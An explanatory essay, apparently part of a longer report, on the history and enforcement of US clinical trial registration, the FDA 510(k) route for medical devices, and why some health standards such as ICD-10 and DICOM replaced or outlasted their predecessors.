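The 1997 law covered trials testing whether a drug worked against a serious or life-threatening disease, if the sponsor needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on 29 February 2000. Its required fields, such as a trial's location, a contact and who could take part, suited patients looking for a trial. It had no field for the primary outcome until October 2004. The National Academies' *Current Registry Activities* noted that the law had no means of ensuring compliance and did not require sponsors to report results.

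By then a scandal over paroxetine, an antidepressant whose maker had suppressed evidence of harm to young people, had made hidden trials a public issue. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop considering unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* reports that trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before their first patient joined, while those already under way had until 13 September 2005.

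Participants at a meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile agreed on 20 items that every registration should contain, and the editors asked for the same 20. The items include the sponsor, the treatment, the target number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes. In 2006 WHO made the list its minimum standard and called for the registration of all trials.

Journals had no power over a company that preferred not to publish, and the editors did not require results. Congress addressed this with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which covered more trials and required sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *History, Policies, and Laws*, the results database opened in September 2008, and reports of side effects became compulsory a year later. Maine passed its own registration law in 2005 and repealed it in 2011.

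The Act left several questions to regulators, including whether sponsors had to post results for products that FDA never approved. HHS required them to in a rule issued in September 2016, which took effect on 18 January 2017. Results are due a year after researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from Oxford's Bennett Institute that tracks compliance, therefore dates the duty's effective start to January 2018, more than ten years after Congress created it.

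| | 1997 law | Editors' rule, 2005 | 2007 law and 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Drug trials for serious diseases | Trials comparing treatments; early safety trials from July 2008 | Most trials of drugs and devices regulated by FDA, except the earliest |
| Deadline to register | 21 days after the first patient joins | Before the first patient joins | 21 days after the first patient joins |
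| Results | Not required | Not required | Within a year, with some extensions |
| Penalty | None in practice | No publication in member journals | Fines; loss of NIH grants |

### The summer of 2005

The registry's own staff compared its contents before and after the editors' deadline (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*).

| Registered by | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
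|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Industry | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Observational studies, all sources | 2,128 | 3,359 |
| Total | 13,153 | 22,714 |

After more than five years of a legal duty to register, the government had entered two thirds of the trials in the registry. The number of registered trials then rose by 73 percent in under five months, and the number of organisations registering them almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

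Drug companies also improved their existing entries. The 1997 law required them to name the treatment but allowed vague names. In May 2005, Merck used a phrase such as "investigational drug" in 120 of its 132 drug trial entries. By October, it did so in only one of 184.

The comparison has no control group, and the editors were not the only people pressing for registration. Members of Congress and legislators in 20 states had introduced bills to require it. But most of the increase came in the weeks just before and after 13 September, a date that mattered only because the editors had chosen it. And more than half of the new trials from universities and similar bodies took place outside the United States, where American law had little reach.

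The figures do not show that journals enforced the same duty better than Congress had, because many of the newly registered trials had never had to register under the 1997 law. Registrations of industry trials that needed FDA clearance still rose from 2,010 to 3,516, though some of those trials may have concerned less serious diseases, which the law did not cover.

Much of the rise also came from registering trials that were already under way. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined 152 trials that ICMJE journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. In 118 of them, recruitment had begun before registration, so the registry could not show what the researchers had planned at the start.

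Researchers kept registering trials, however. *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), written by the editors who had made the rule, reported that the registry held over 40,000 trials by April 2007 and was gaining more than 200 a week.

### Why a dozen journals could do it

The ICMJE's rule bound only 12 journals, but they were the ones in which researchers most wanted to publish. Nobody knows at the start of a trial whether its result will be of interest to a leading journal, so anyone who hoped to publish in one had to register the trial. The rule therefore reached many trials that were later published elsewhere or not at all.

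Registering was also easy. ClinicalTrials.gov had been running for five years and accepted any trial from any country, so the editors did not have to build a registry or persuade researchers to agree on a format. A researcher could register without waiting for anyone else to do so, unlike a hospital changing its message format.

The journals had to act together, because one that adopted the rule alone might have lost good papers to its rivals. Twelve editors could agree much more easily than a legislature, and scores of other journals then adopted the same rule. The editors also gave almost a year's notice, which left time to prepare for sponsors who, according to Laine and colleagues, feared that registration would be a burden and stifle competition.

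The drug industry quickly changed its position. In January 2005 its main associations in the United States, Europe and Japan promised to register all trials except exploratory ones, whatever the disease. The National Academies describe this promise as partly a response to the editors.

### What became fixed

Every registered trial has a public number, which on ClinicalTrials.gov is "NCT" followed by eight digits. Journals print the number in the abstract, and FDA uses it in warning letters. A trial registered in two countries will have two numbers, but WHO's list includes a field for any additional numbers. According to *Clinical Trial Registration*, a post for International Clinical Trials Day, WHO's search portal now draws on 17 primary registries as well as ClinicalTrials.gov.

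The 20 items also remain the core of a registration, though sponsors must now supply more. Registries could add fields without discarding old records.

Registration as a condition of publication is the most widely accepted of the three, at least in principle. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports that more than 2,900 journals support the ICMJE's general guidelines, but cites a 2014 survey in which editors applied the registration rule inconsistently.

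The rule has worked best in prominent journals. *Are non-constant rates and non-proportional treatment effects accounted for*, a review of trials in four journals that had adopted the policy, found that no trial begun before July 2005 had been registered before it started. A clear majority of later trials were registered before they started or shortly afterwards. A study of 698 trials in five leading journals found that 96 percent reported a registration number but only 60 percent had been registered before enrolment.

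The timing was worse elsewhere. Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, found that only 33 of 108 trials published in one large open-access journal series in 2013 had been registered before enrolment.

### Outcomes in free text

A registry entry can reveal that a trial's primary outcome was later changed only if the entry is specific, and the first entries often were not. In the summer of 2005, companies left the primary outcome blank for 24 percent of new industry trials. Novartis filled it in for 8 of its 239 trials. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 of the primary outcomes that the ten largest drug companies did enter.

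| What the entry contained | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 17% | Tolerability |
| A general area | 19% | Glucose regulation |
| A measure but no time | 23% | Number of hospitalizations |
| A time but no measure | 10% | Tumor response at 3 months |
| A measure and a time | 31% | Mortality from any cause at 30 days |

If an entry promises only "glucose regulation", researchers who measured blood sugar in five ways can report whichever looks best without contradicting it.

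The registry now has separate boxes for the measure and the time, but people still write the entries in their own words, and someone has to compare them with the published paper. The COMPare project in Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or, if no protocol was available, its registry entry (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). Checking each of the 67 trials took between one and seven hours.

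The team found that 58 of the 67 trials either left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. This was a strict test, because the average trial had planned 12 secondary outcomes and missing even one counted against it. It is more worrying that 13 trials failed to report at least one primary outcome. The papers also contained 365 outcomes that the researchers had not planned and did not identify as new.

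COMPare wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, two of the journals behind the 2005 rule, rejected every letter COMPare sent them. Some editors disagreed with the standard itself. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it left the main results unchanged.

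### Did registration change what trials found?

If registration stops researchers from picking their best outcome, published trials should report fewer successes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, tested this with 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. They chose large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished trials could not explain a change.

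| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

A drop from 57 to 8 percent is very unlikely to be chance. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out the explanation that later trials were harder to win because they compared new drugs with effective ones, since about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. Of the 25 later trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

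Their own list of trials suggests a different reading, though. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. Those trials could have registered before publication, but most of them probably could not have registered before enrolment. Only one of the 18 found a benefit, as did only one of the seven that started in 2000 or later. The success rate had therefore already fallen among trials planned before the registry existed.

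Registering before publication may still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes. But around the same time, patients in trials probably began receiving better ordinary care, which leaves a new drug less to add, and researchers had begun to report their methods more fully. Large trials also often find no benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, and only 33 significantly favoured the new treatment on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin describe registration as the explanation most strongly associated with the trend, and their before-and-after comparison of 55 trials cannot show that registration caused it.

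### Results on time

The evidence on the 2007 law's reporting duty is easier to interpret, because the law sets a deadline and the registry records when results arrive. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. About 41 percent had reported within the year allowed and 64 percent had reported at all, with companies doing better than universities.

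FDA (2026) reported in April that 29.6 percent of the trials "highly likely" to be under the duty and past their deadline had no results on the registry. The earlier Oxford study found 36 percent, so reporting may have improved a little, though FDA may have counted a somewhat different set of trials. On 30 March the agency had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials.

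Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. On average, sponsors took more than a year to post results. Some of these delays were probably legal, because the law lets a company postpone posting while it seeks approval for a new drug.

These figures cover only a small part of the registry. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that fewer than 15 percent of the studies registered as starting between January 2017 and January 2023 fall under the legal duty. The rest include observational studies, trials of psychological treatments, and phase 1 trials, the first small tests of a drug's safety in people. NIH requires results from every trial it funds, including phase 1, but many other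 trials have no such requirement.

### Fines that nobody has paid

The law's best-known penalty is a fine of up to $10,000 a day, an amount that now rises with inflation, but in practice the threat is much smaller. In March 2026, for example, FDA sent a preliminary notice to the Canadian company Duchesnay, which had tested its morning sickness drug in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in 2022 but never completed the submission. FDA gave the company 30 days before it would look at the case again. If the results were still missing, FDA could send a formal notice of noncompliance.

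The daily fine can begin only 30 days after a formal notice. Without that notice, a sponsor faces at most one $10,000 penalty for all the violations in a case, however late its results are.

FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after the Act. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a 2026 summary by the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, eight formal ones and no fines. At that rate, FDA would need more than 160 years to send preliminary notices for 3,000 trials. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

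Califf, who led FDA until January 2025, and three colleagues at the agency give reasons for this record. FDA must prove that a trial falls under the law, sometimes using information that is not public, and must divide its staff among all the trials it oversees. They also worry that too much attention to FDA lets universities and companies neglect their own responsibilities. They were defending their own agency, but their point about universities is consistent with the Oxford figures.

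### Lock-in or lack of enforcement?

FDA has had the power to fine sponsors since 2007 and could use it without changing the registry or asking sponsors to coordinate, so the lack of fines is not a case of lock-in. Its notices also seem to work. Califf and colleagues call them very effective for the trials they cover, and UAEM, a campaign group that wants much tougher enforcement, agrees. Both judgements are based on a few hundred notices, and FDA probably chose cases it expected to win.

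Journals face a harder choice when researchers have registered a trial late or switched its outcomes. In 2004, editors could easily threaten to refuse unregistered trials because researchers could still comply. Once a trial is finished, rejecting it for late registration wastes a result that patients took risks to produce, and another journal will probably publish it anyway. Checking for switched outcomes also takes hours of skilled work per paper. These problems weaken enforcement too, but they would persist even if editors were sincere about the rule.

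The exemption for phase 1 trials comes closer to lock-in. The editors exempted these trials in 2005, then decided that early safety findings were worth making public and included the trials from July 2008. They could make this change by agreeing among themselves. Congress wrote a similar exemption into the 2007 Act, and HHS cannot remove it by regulation, just as it cannot extend HIPAA to fitness app makers. Companies also have a reason to defend the exemption, since early registration can reveal their projects to competitors.

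The 2007 Act also grandfathered trials that had already finished, including those behind most of the drugs that doctors were prescribing at the time. HHS had also made a narrower exemption, which excused sponsors from posting results for some trials that ended before the 2016 rule took effect, if FDA approved the product only after the trial ended. In February 2020 a federal court ruled against HHS, and Certara warned companies in *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov* that records once in compliance could now count as noncompliant.

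Courts and regulators can do less about older trials. A sponsor that still has the data could post results from a 1980s trial, but it is too late to register that trial before its first patient joined. Registration can guard against switched outcomes for those drugs only if someone tests them again.

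## How did a transitional route for medical devices become the usual one?

The 2007 law exempted trials that had already ended, and no new trials can join that group. Congress had similarly *grandfathered* medical devices in 1976, exempting those that already existed when the rule began, but it also let new products in on the same terms. Most devices that FDA reviews before sale now reach the market by resembling one already sold.

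Before 1976, most devices went on sale without any review. In 1970 a government study group linked devices to 10,000 injuries over ten years, 751 of them fatal, and pacemaker failures a few years later pushed Congress to act. The Medical Device Amendments, signed on 28 May 1976, sorted devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Example | What Congress planned in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
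| I, low risk | Tongue depressors | General rules, such as good manufacturing practice | Congress exempted most new types from review in 1997 |
| II, moderate risk | Powered wheelchairs | FDA would write a performance standard for each type | FDA wrote very few, and Congress made them optional in 1990 |
| III, high risk | Pacemakers | Makers would prove safety and effectiveness to get *premarket approval* | FDA was still calling in evidence on older types in 2011 |

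### Why older devices could stay, and new ones could join them

Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief lawyer until 1975, helped write the bill. His account, in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), begins with earlier laws that had handled existing products badly. In 1958 Congress gave makers of food additives three years to win approval for what they already sold, and had to extend the deadline twice. The 1962 drug law left FDA with 8,000 old applications to review, and 20 products were still unresolved 48 years later. Patients also depended on pacemakers and heart valves that FDA could not take off the market while it reviewed them.

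Letting old devices stay on the market raised a question of fairness to their competitors. Under one Senate bill, a company already selling a device would have had up to five years to get approval, while a newcomer with a nearly identical device would have needed approval before selling it. Hutt described this as a five-year monopoly for existing products. The final law avoided it by letting a new device enter the market on the same terms as an older one, called the *predicate*, if the two were "substantially equivalent".

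Section 510(k) of the amended drug and device law required device makers to notify FDA at least 90 days before starting to sell a device. Hutt said the drafters meant this as a reporting duty, so that FDA would know what was on the market. Until 1990, a company could start selling if FDA had not objected within the 90 days.

Some companies hurried to get their products into the older group. James O'Reilly, then a junior lawyer at Procter & Gamble and a member of the industry's negotiating team, recalls one case in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019). Just before the law took effect, the company's Memphis factory sent a few cases of hospital gowns and feeding kits to a warehouse 38 minutes away in Mississippi. Because the goods had crossed a state line, they counted as old devices.

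### The reviews that came late or never

O'Reilly says the negotiators saw equivalence as a "temporary bridge". They expected FDA to sort every type of device into a class, write the standards for Class II, and call for evidence on the older Class III devices. Most new products would then reach the market through those arrangements.

Congress did not provide the money. FDA did not finish classifying the older devices until 1988, and according to O'Reilly, it had closely examined ten of the 1,200 high-risk (Class III) devices by 1990. Until FDA wrote a standard or called for evidence, manufacturers only had to show equivalence for moderate-risk and high-risk devices, as they did for low-risk ones.

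FDA also had a practical reason to find devices equivalent. Any new device it found not equivalent went automatically into Class III, and FDA then had to do a full approval review or reclassify it. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that from 1976 to 2009, FDA found only 1 to 4 percent of each year's notices not equivalent.

Over time, fewer new products resembled anything sold in 1976. The FDA therefore let companies compare a new device with a more recent one it had already cleared, provided that the chain of comparisons led back to a device from before the Act. In 1990 Congress approved this practice, dropped the need to trace the chain, and defined equivalence for the first time. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate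 and raises no different safety questions.

### Ninety-five ancestors

Small differences can add up over a chain of predicates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hip implant on sale in 1975 had a 28-millimetre ball, and that FDA accepts a ball up to 5 percent larger than its predicate's. The next ball could measure 29.4 millimetres and the one after 30.9. The tenth new device could have a ball of nearly 46 millimetres without anyone having compared it with the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, describes this kind of drift.

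One example is the ASR XL, a hip implant from Johnson & Johnson's DePuy division with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. DePuy had told FDA that the implant was equivalent to earlier devices or parts of devices, whose makers had made the same kind of claim about still earlier ones. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced these claims back through 95 devices. FDA had never assessed many of them for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because patients did badly with them.

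The 95 devices form a branching tree because one notice can cite several predicates. If every device cited three, four generations would contain up to 120 ancestors (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). A company can also cite parts of earlier devices, so it can use the ball from one branch and the cup from another, even if no earlier device had combined them.

DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after surgeons had fitted about 93,000 worldwide. Ardaugh and colleagues wrote that FDA had cleared a device "never shown to be safe and effective", and that a trial might have exposed the problem. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they also noted that Australia's national joint registry showed the implant's high rate of repeat surgery after nine months.

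A trial might also have missed it. If 2 percent of patients with a new hip needed repeat surgery in the first year, compared with 1 percent of those with older hips, a trial would need more than 2,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A national registry can include that many patients, but only after surgeons have started using the device.

In 2016 FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, and makers no longer sell them in the United States. FDA can therefore close the route for one type of device without a new law, though in this case it took 40 years.

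### How many devices use the route

From 2008 to 2017, FDA cleared 28,246 devices under section 510(k) and gave 310 full approval, according to a count from FDA databases in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021). Of these devices, 98.9 percent came through 510(k). The count leaves out the few novel devices that used the *de novo* route, in which FDA reviews a low-risk or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The pace has not slowed much since. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found 48,376 clearances from 2008 to 2023, or about 3,000 a year.

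The share is much lower among all devices on sale. Of the devices that makers listed with FDA between 2002 and 2007, about a third came through 510(k) and 67 percent were exempt from review, mostly because they were low-risk.

Most AI-enabled devices have also come through 510(k), including about 97 percent of the roughly 690 on FDA's public list in late 2023. The list passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* reports that products whose makers had not tested them prospectively, on new patients, were more likely to be recalled.

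### The recommendation to replace it

In 2009 FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and encouraged innovation. The institute's committee concluded in July 2011 that the route could never test safety and effectiveness as long as it judged new devices by their similarity to any device already cleared. It advised FDA to stop investing in the route and to gather the information needed to design a new system for Congress to enact.

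The committee did not believe that there was a public health crisis, and it thought that long clinical use gave some confidence in older devices. It also said that it lacked the information to design the replacement itself.

That last point made the report easy to reject. According to FDAnews' *IOM* (2011), FDA's device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, said the agency did not think Congress should eliminate the process, and the trade association AdvaMed objected to replacing it with an untried system that nobody had specified. Congress did not take up the recommendation. In 2012 it ordered FDA to withdraw a draft guidance that companies feared would make them file new notices for more of their product changes.

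Later reforms have adjusted the route but kept it.

- In 2012 Congress made the *de novo* route easier to use. Officials discussed further changes to it in October 2026, according to RAPS's *Experts offer insights on de novo requests, MDUFA VI changes*.
- In 2019 FDA began to let makers of some well-understood devices meet published performance criteria instead of testing directly against a predicate.
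- In September 2023 FDA published three draft guidances, one of them on choosing better predicates (Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*). FDA's agenda still lists that one as "under construction".
- FDA has continued to exempt low-risk products from 510(k), including five more types named in RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification*.

### Are recalls rare?

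Defenders of the route say that most cleared devices carry little risk and few fail badly. Figures from Dubin and colleagues, who followed each device until the end of 2019, support this.

| | Cleared under 510(k) | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Most serious category of recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

Critics had often cited a study by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, which found that 71 percent of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved 510(k) devices. But about 99 percent of reviewed devices go through the 510(k) route, so most recalls would be expected to involve 510(k) devices anyway.

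Fully approved devices are the riskiest, so the table does not show that 510(k) reviews are better at catching faults. The method of counting also favours 510(k). FDA usually records changes to an approved device, and any recalls they cause, under the original approval, but a significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new notice and counts as a new device.

FDA has made the recall rate look even lower. According to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, a 2023 news report, the agency compared fewer than 150 serious recalls over five years with 120,000 cleared devices, a rate of about 0.1 percent. At 3,000 clearances a year, clearing that many devices would take 40 years, and many of them are probably no longer on sale. Dubin and colleagues' estimate of 0.8 percent is therefore fairer.

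*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) studied 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a serious recall between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Devices with such predicates were about six times as likely to have a serious recall as matched devices without them. A recalled device can legally serve as a predicate unless FDA or a court has ordered it off the market.

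Some of that extra risk may come from the type of product. Infusion pumps, for instance, may fail more often than bandages regardless of which predicates they cite. Another 2023 study found that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81 percent more likely than average to be recalled themselves. But it also found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates, according to MedTech Dive. This weakens the complaint that relying on old technology is the main danger.

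Recalls are an imperfect measure because they depend on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it. The defence is convincing for the average cleared device but weaker for implants, which patients cannot simply stop using. In Dhawan and colleagues' study, companies recalled 4 percent of lasers and similar equipment but 11 percent of surgical mesh and tissue grafts.

### Why the exempted group keeps growing

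If the 1976 exemption had covered only devices already on sale, it would have mattered less each year as those products went out of use. Substantial equivalence made it matter more, because each cleared device gives later companies another product to cite. Every clearance is a precedent that binds FDA unless it rescinds the decision or bars the device. Of the 156 recalled devices in Kadakia and colleagues' study, 104 had already served as predicates for 265 others. Dhawan and colleagues cite a finding that 97 percent of the surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 descended from six products sold before 1976.

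Companies also benefit from staying on the route. *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of 239 venture-backed firms, which found that a firm's second product tended to clear faster if it cited the firm's own first one. This gives a firm with a cleared product a reason to defend the rule and to keep its next design similar to the last.

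Leaving the route takes more work as more devices use it. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker because a 510(k) review concerns "equivalence, not safety". The Court put the average review at 20 hours, against 1,200 for a full approval. At those rates, clearing 2,825 devices a year, the average in Dubin and colleagues' study, takes about 56,000 hours, or some 33 full-time reviewers. Giving them all full approval would take about 3.4 million hours, or some 2,000 reviewers. The hours per review are decades old. The Institute of Medicine never proposed full approval for every device, so a replacement would take fewer hours, but nobody has worked out how many.

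The FDA can still close the route to one type of device at a time, as it did with metal-on-metal hips. It sorts devices into about 1,700 types.

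## Which early health standards were replaced, and what made the others last?

HL7 version 2, HIPAA's definitions and the 510(k) route are well known partly because they lasted, so they cannot show how often early standards survive. If ninety out of a hundred early standards had vanished within ten years, historians would mostly write about the other ten, which would all look hard to change. The political scientist Eric Patashnik made a similar point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, saying that people think government programmes are immortal because they look at Social Security and overlook the ones that ended.

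Leaving out the standards that were replaced also makes it harder to explain why others lasted. For example, the 510(k) route may have lasted because it stays in force unless Congress acts, but that cannot be the whole reason if rules that disappeared had the same protection.

### Diagnosis codes

American hospitals began using ICD-9, the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, in 1979. Insurers use the diagnosis code on a claim to judge whether the treatment fits the illness, and Medicare uses the code to help set hospital payments.

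By the 2000s the scheme, with about 14,000 diagnosis codes, was running out of room for new ones. A Colles' fracture, a common kind of broken wrist, had the code 813.41 whichever wrist it was. In the American version of ICD-10, which has nearly 70,000 codes, the same injury can be S52.531A. S52.53 means a Colles' fracture, 1 means the right side, and A means that the patient is still having active treatment and the bone did not break the skin.

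The World Health Organization's member states approved ICD-10 in 1990. HHS did not propose it for American billing until August 2008, and the start date then moved several times.

| Decision | Start date |
|---|---|
| HHS proposal, August 2008 | October 2011 |
| HHS final rule, January 2009 | October 2013 |
| HHS delay, September 2012 | October 2014 |
| Act of Congress, April 2014 | No earlier than October 2015 |

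Congress made the last change in one sentence of a bill about Medicare's payments to doctors. HHS estimated that a one-year delay would cost between $1 billion and $6.6 billion, because organisations that had prepared had to maintain two sets of plans. Each delay also rewarded organisations that had not prepared, giving them a reason to ask for another.

Doctors' groups objected mainly to the cost. In a 2008 study for several of these groups, the consultancy Nachimson Advisors estimated that a three-doctor practice would spend about $83,000. A survey published in 2015, shortly before the change, found that practices with up to six clinicians had spent about $8,200 on average. The survey covered only practices that chose to answer, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

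The switch finally happened on 1 October 2015. CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward* (2015) gave Medicare's figures for the first four weeks, and LogixHealth (2016), a billing company, republished the agency's figures for the whole quarter.

| Medicare claims | Earlier baseline | 1–27 October 2015 | October–December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted per day | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | 4.6 million |
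| Rejected as incomplete or invalid | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-10 code | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Denied | 10% | 10.1% | 9.9% |

The fall in invalid codes means little, because CMS had estimated the baseline for it from test claims. Medicare had also promised that for a year it would not deny doctors' claims just because a code was too general, as long as the code came from the right family. The figures also leave out private insurers and the extra time staff spent looking up codes. Still, Medicare kept paying claims at the usual rate, which many doctors had doubted would happen.

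After earlier delays, a fixed date made the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 possible. Hospitals coded treatment given on 30 September in ICD-9 and treatment given the next day in ICD-10, so nobody had to recode old claims. Medicare, the largest payer, refused the old codes for new treatment, and HIPAA required other health insurers to do the same. The industry had also moved in 2012 to version 5010 of the billing formats, which, unlike the previous version, could carry the new codes.

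### An image format with a 50-pin plug

In the early 1980s, hospitals could usually read a scanner's images only with equipment from the same maker. The American College of Radiology and the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) formed a joint committee in 1983 to write a common standard, and they published it in 1985. The standard specified a 50-pin plug that connected one machine directly to another. To send images over a network, a hospital needed an extra device between the machine and the network, as NEMA's *DICOM PS3.1 2019e* (2019) explains.

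Few manufacturers used the ACR-NEMA standard. *ACR-NEMA standards activity* (Horii, Hill and colleagues, 1990) reported that products were only just getting past the prototype stage five years after the standard was published. DICOM's official timeline, *History*, says the second version, released in 1988, gained acceptance among vendors, but the trade press at the time reported that it was never widely adopted. In Health Imaging's *DICOM Turns 20*, a consultant who worked on the standard recalls that only "a couple of manufacturers" implemented the early versions.

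The committee therefore had little to lose when it redesigned the format in 1993 for ordinary computer networks and renamed it Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM). In the NEMA section that voted on it, 18 of the 21 vendors were in favour, one abstained and two did not vote, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *DICOM approval sets stage for vendor connectivity* (1993). The small installed base and the small number of voters both made the change easier, but because they occurred together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

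The redesign kept much of the old format. According to a history by JIRA, the Japanese association of imaging manufacturers, DICOM inherited the numbered tags that label each item of data and the arrangement of images into series and examinations. The 1993 version still allowed the 50-pin plug as one of three kinds of connection. JIRA also describes a Japanese scheme for storing images in the 1988 format on magneto-optical disks. Revisions could not keep up with the growing number of images, and hospitals stopped using the scheme.

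DICOM has now lasted 33 years. Larobina (2023) reports in *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard* that it covers about 80 kinds of imaging and that its committees revise it five times a year. Some of its faults resemble those of HL7 version 2. Nobody certifies that a machine complies, and manufacturers can add private fields whose meaning the standard does not define. Some manufacturers use these fields even for data that has a public field. Brain researchers have built a separate standard for their own work, but hospitals' archives are full of DICOM files, and a redesign as unconstrained as the one in 1993 would now be far more expensive.

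### Maine's trial registration law

In 2005 Maine became the first American state to require drug companies to publish information about their trials. For drugs sold in Maine, the law covered trials that companies had run or sponsored since October 2002. Because nearly every large drug company sells there, campaigners expected the law to make most company research public, according to Consumer Reports' *Maine first state in nation to require public clinical trials*.

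The statute required only four things: who ran the trial, its purpose, its dates and its results, including side effects. In 2009 state officials proposed a list of 26 items. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, objected in its *Comments in Response to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2009) that the legislature had never authorised such a list and that few patients or doctors would read the extra data.

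Two years later, *An Act To Make Certain Prescription Drug Disclosure Laws Consistent with Federal* (Maine State Legislature, 2011) repealed the reporting duty. Federal law had made Maine's law only partly redundant, despite what the title suggests. The federal Act of 2007 would override state registration laws once NIH issued its final regulations, which were overdue. Giesting, Dow and Gottlieb (2011), in *Maine Repeals Pharmaceutical Disclosure Requirements*, told drug companies that the override had not yet taken effect and that Maine still required some reports that federal law did not, such as those on observational studies. The federal law was stronger in other ways, since it applied nationwide and threatened sponsors with heavy fines and the loss of federal grants.

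Companies gained from the repeal because they no longer had to follow two sets of rules. The public registry stayed open, so few people in Maine noticed a loss. The state's budget for its drug trial and drug marketing programmes fell by $223,000 a year. A scheme that sent independent advisers to doctors had received half of a $1,000 annual fee on each manufacturer, which the Act replaced with a separate $500 fee for the scheme. Republicans had won the governorship and both chambers of the legislature from the Democrats in November 2010, which probably helped the repeal too.

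### How long policies usually last

Measuring how often laws survive requires a complete list of them, including the forgotten ones. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell compiled one for federal programmes. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the list covers all 2,059 programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, changes and closures were common, and became more common when control of Congress changed parties.

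According to Patashnik's summary of the study, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At 4.5 percent a year, about 37 percent would do so within the decade (1 − 0.955^10). But these were spending programmes, which Congress has to fund every year. A billing format or a legal definition costs the government almost nothing to leave unchanged, so it may well last longer.

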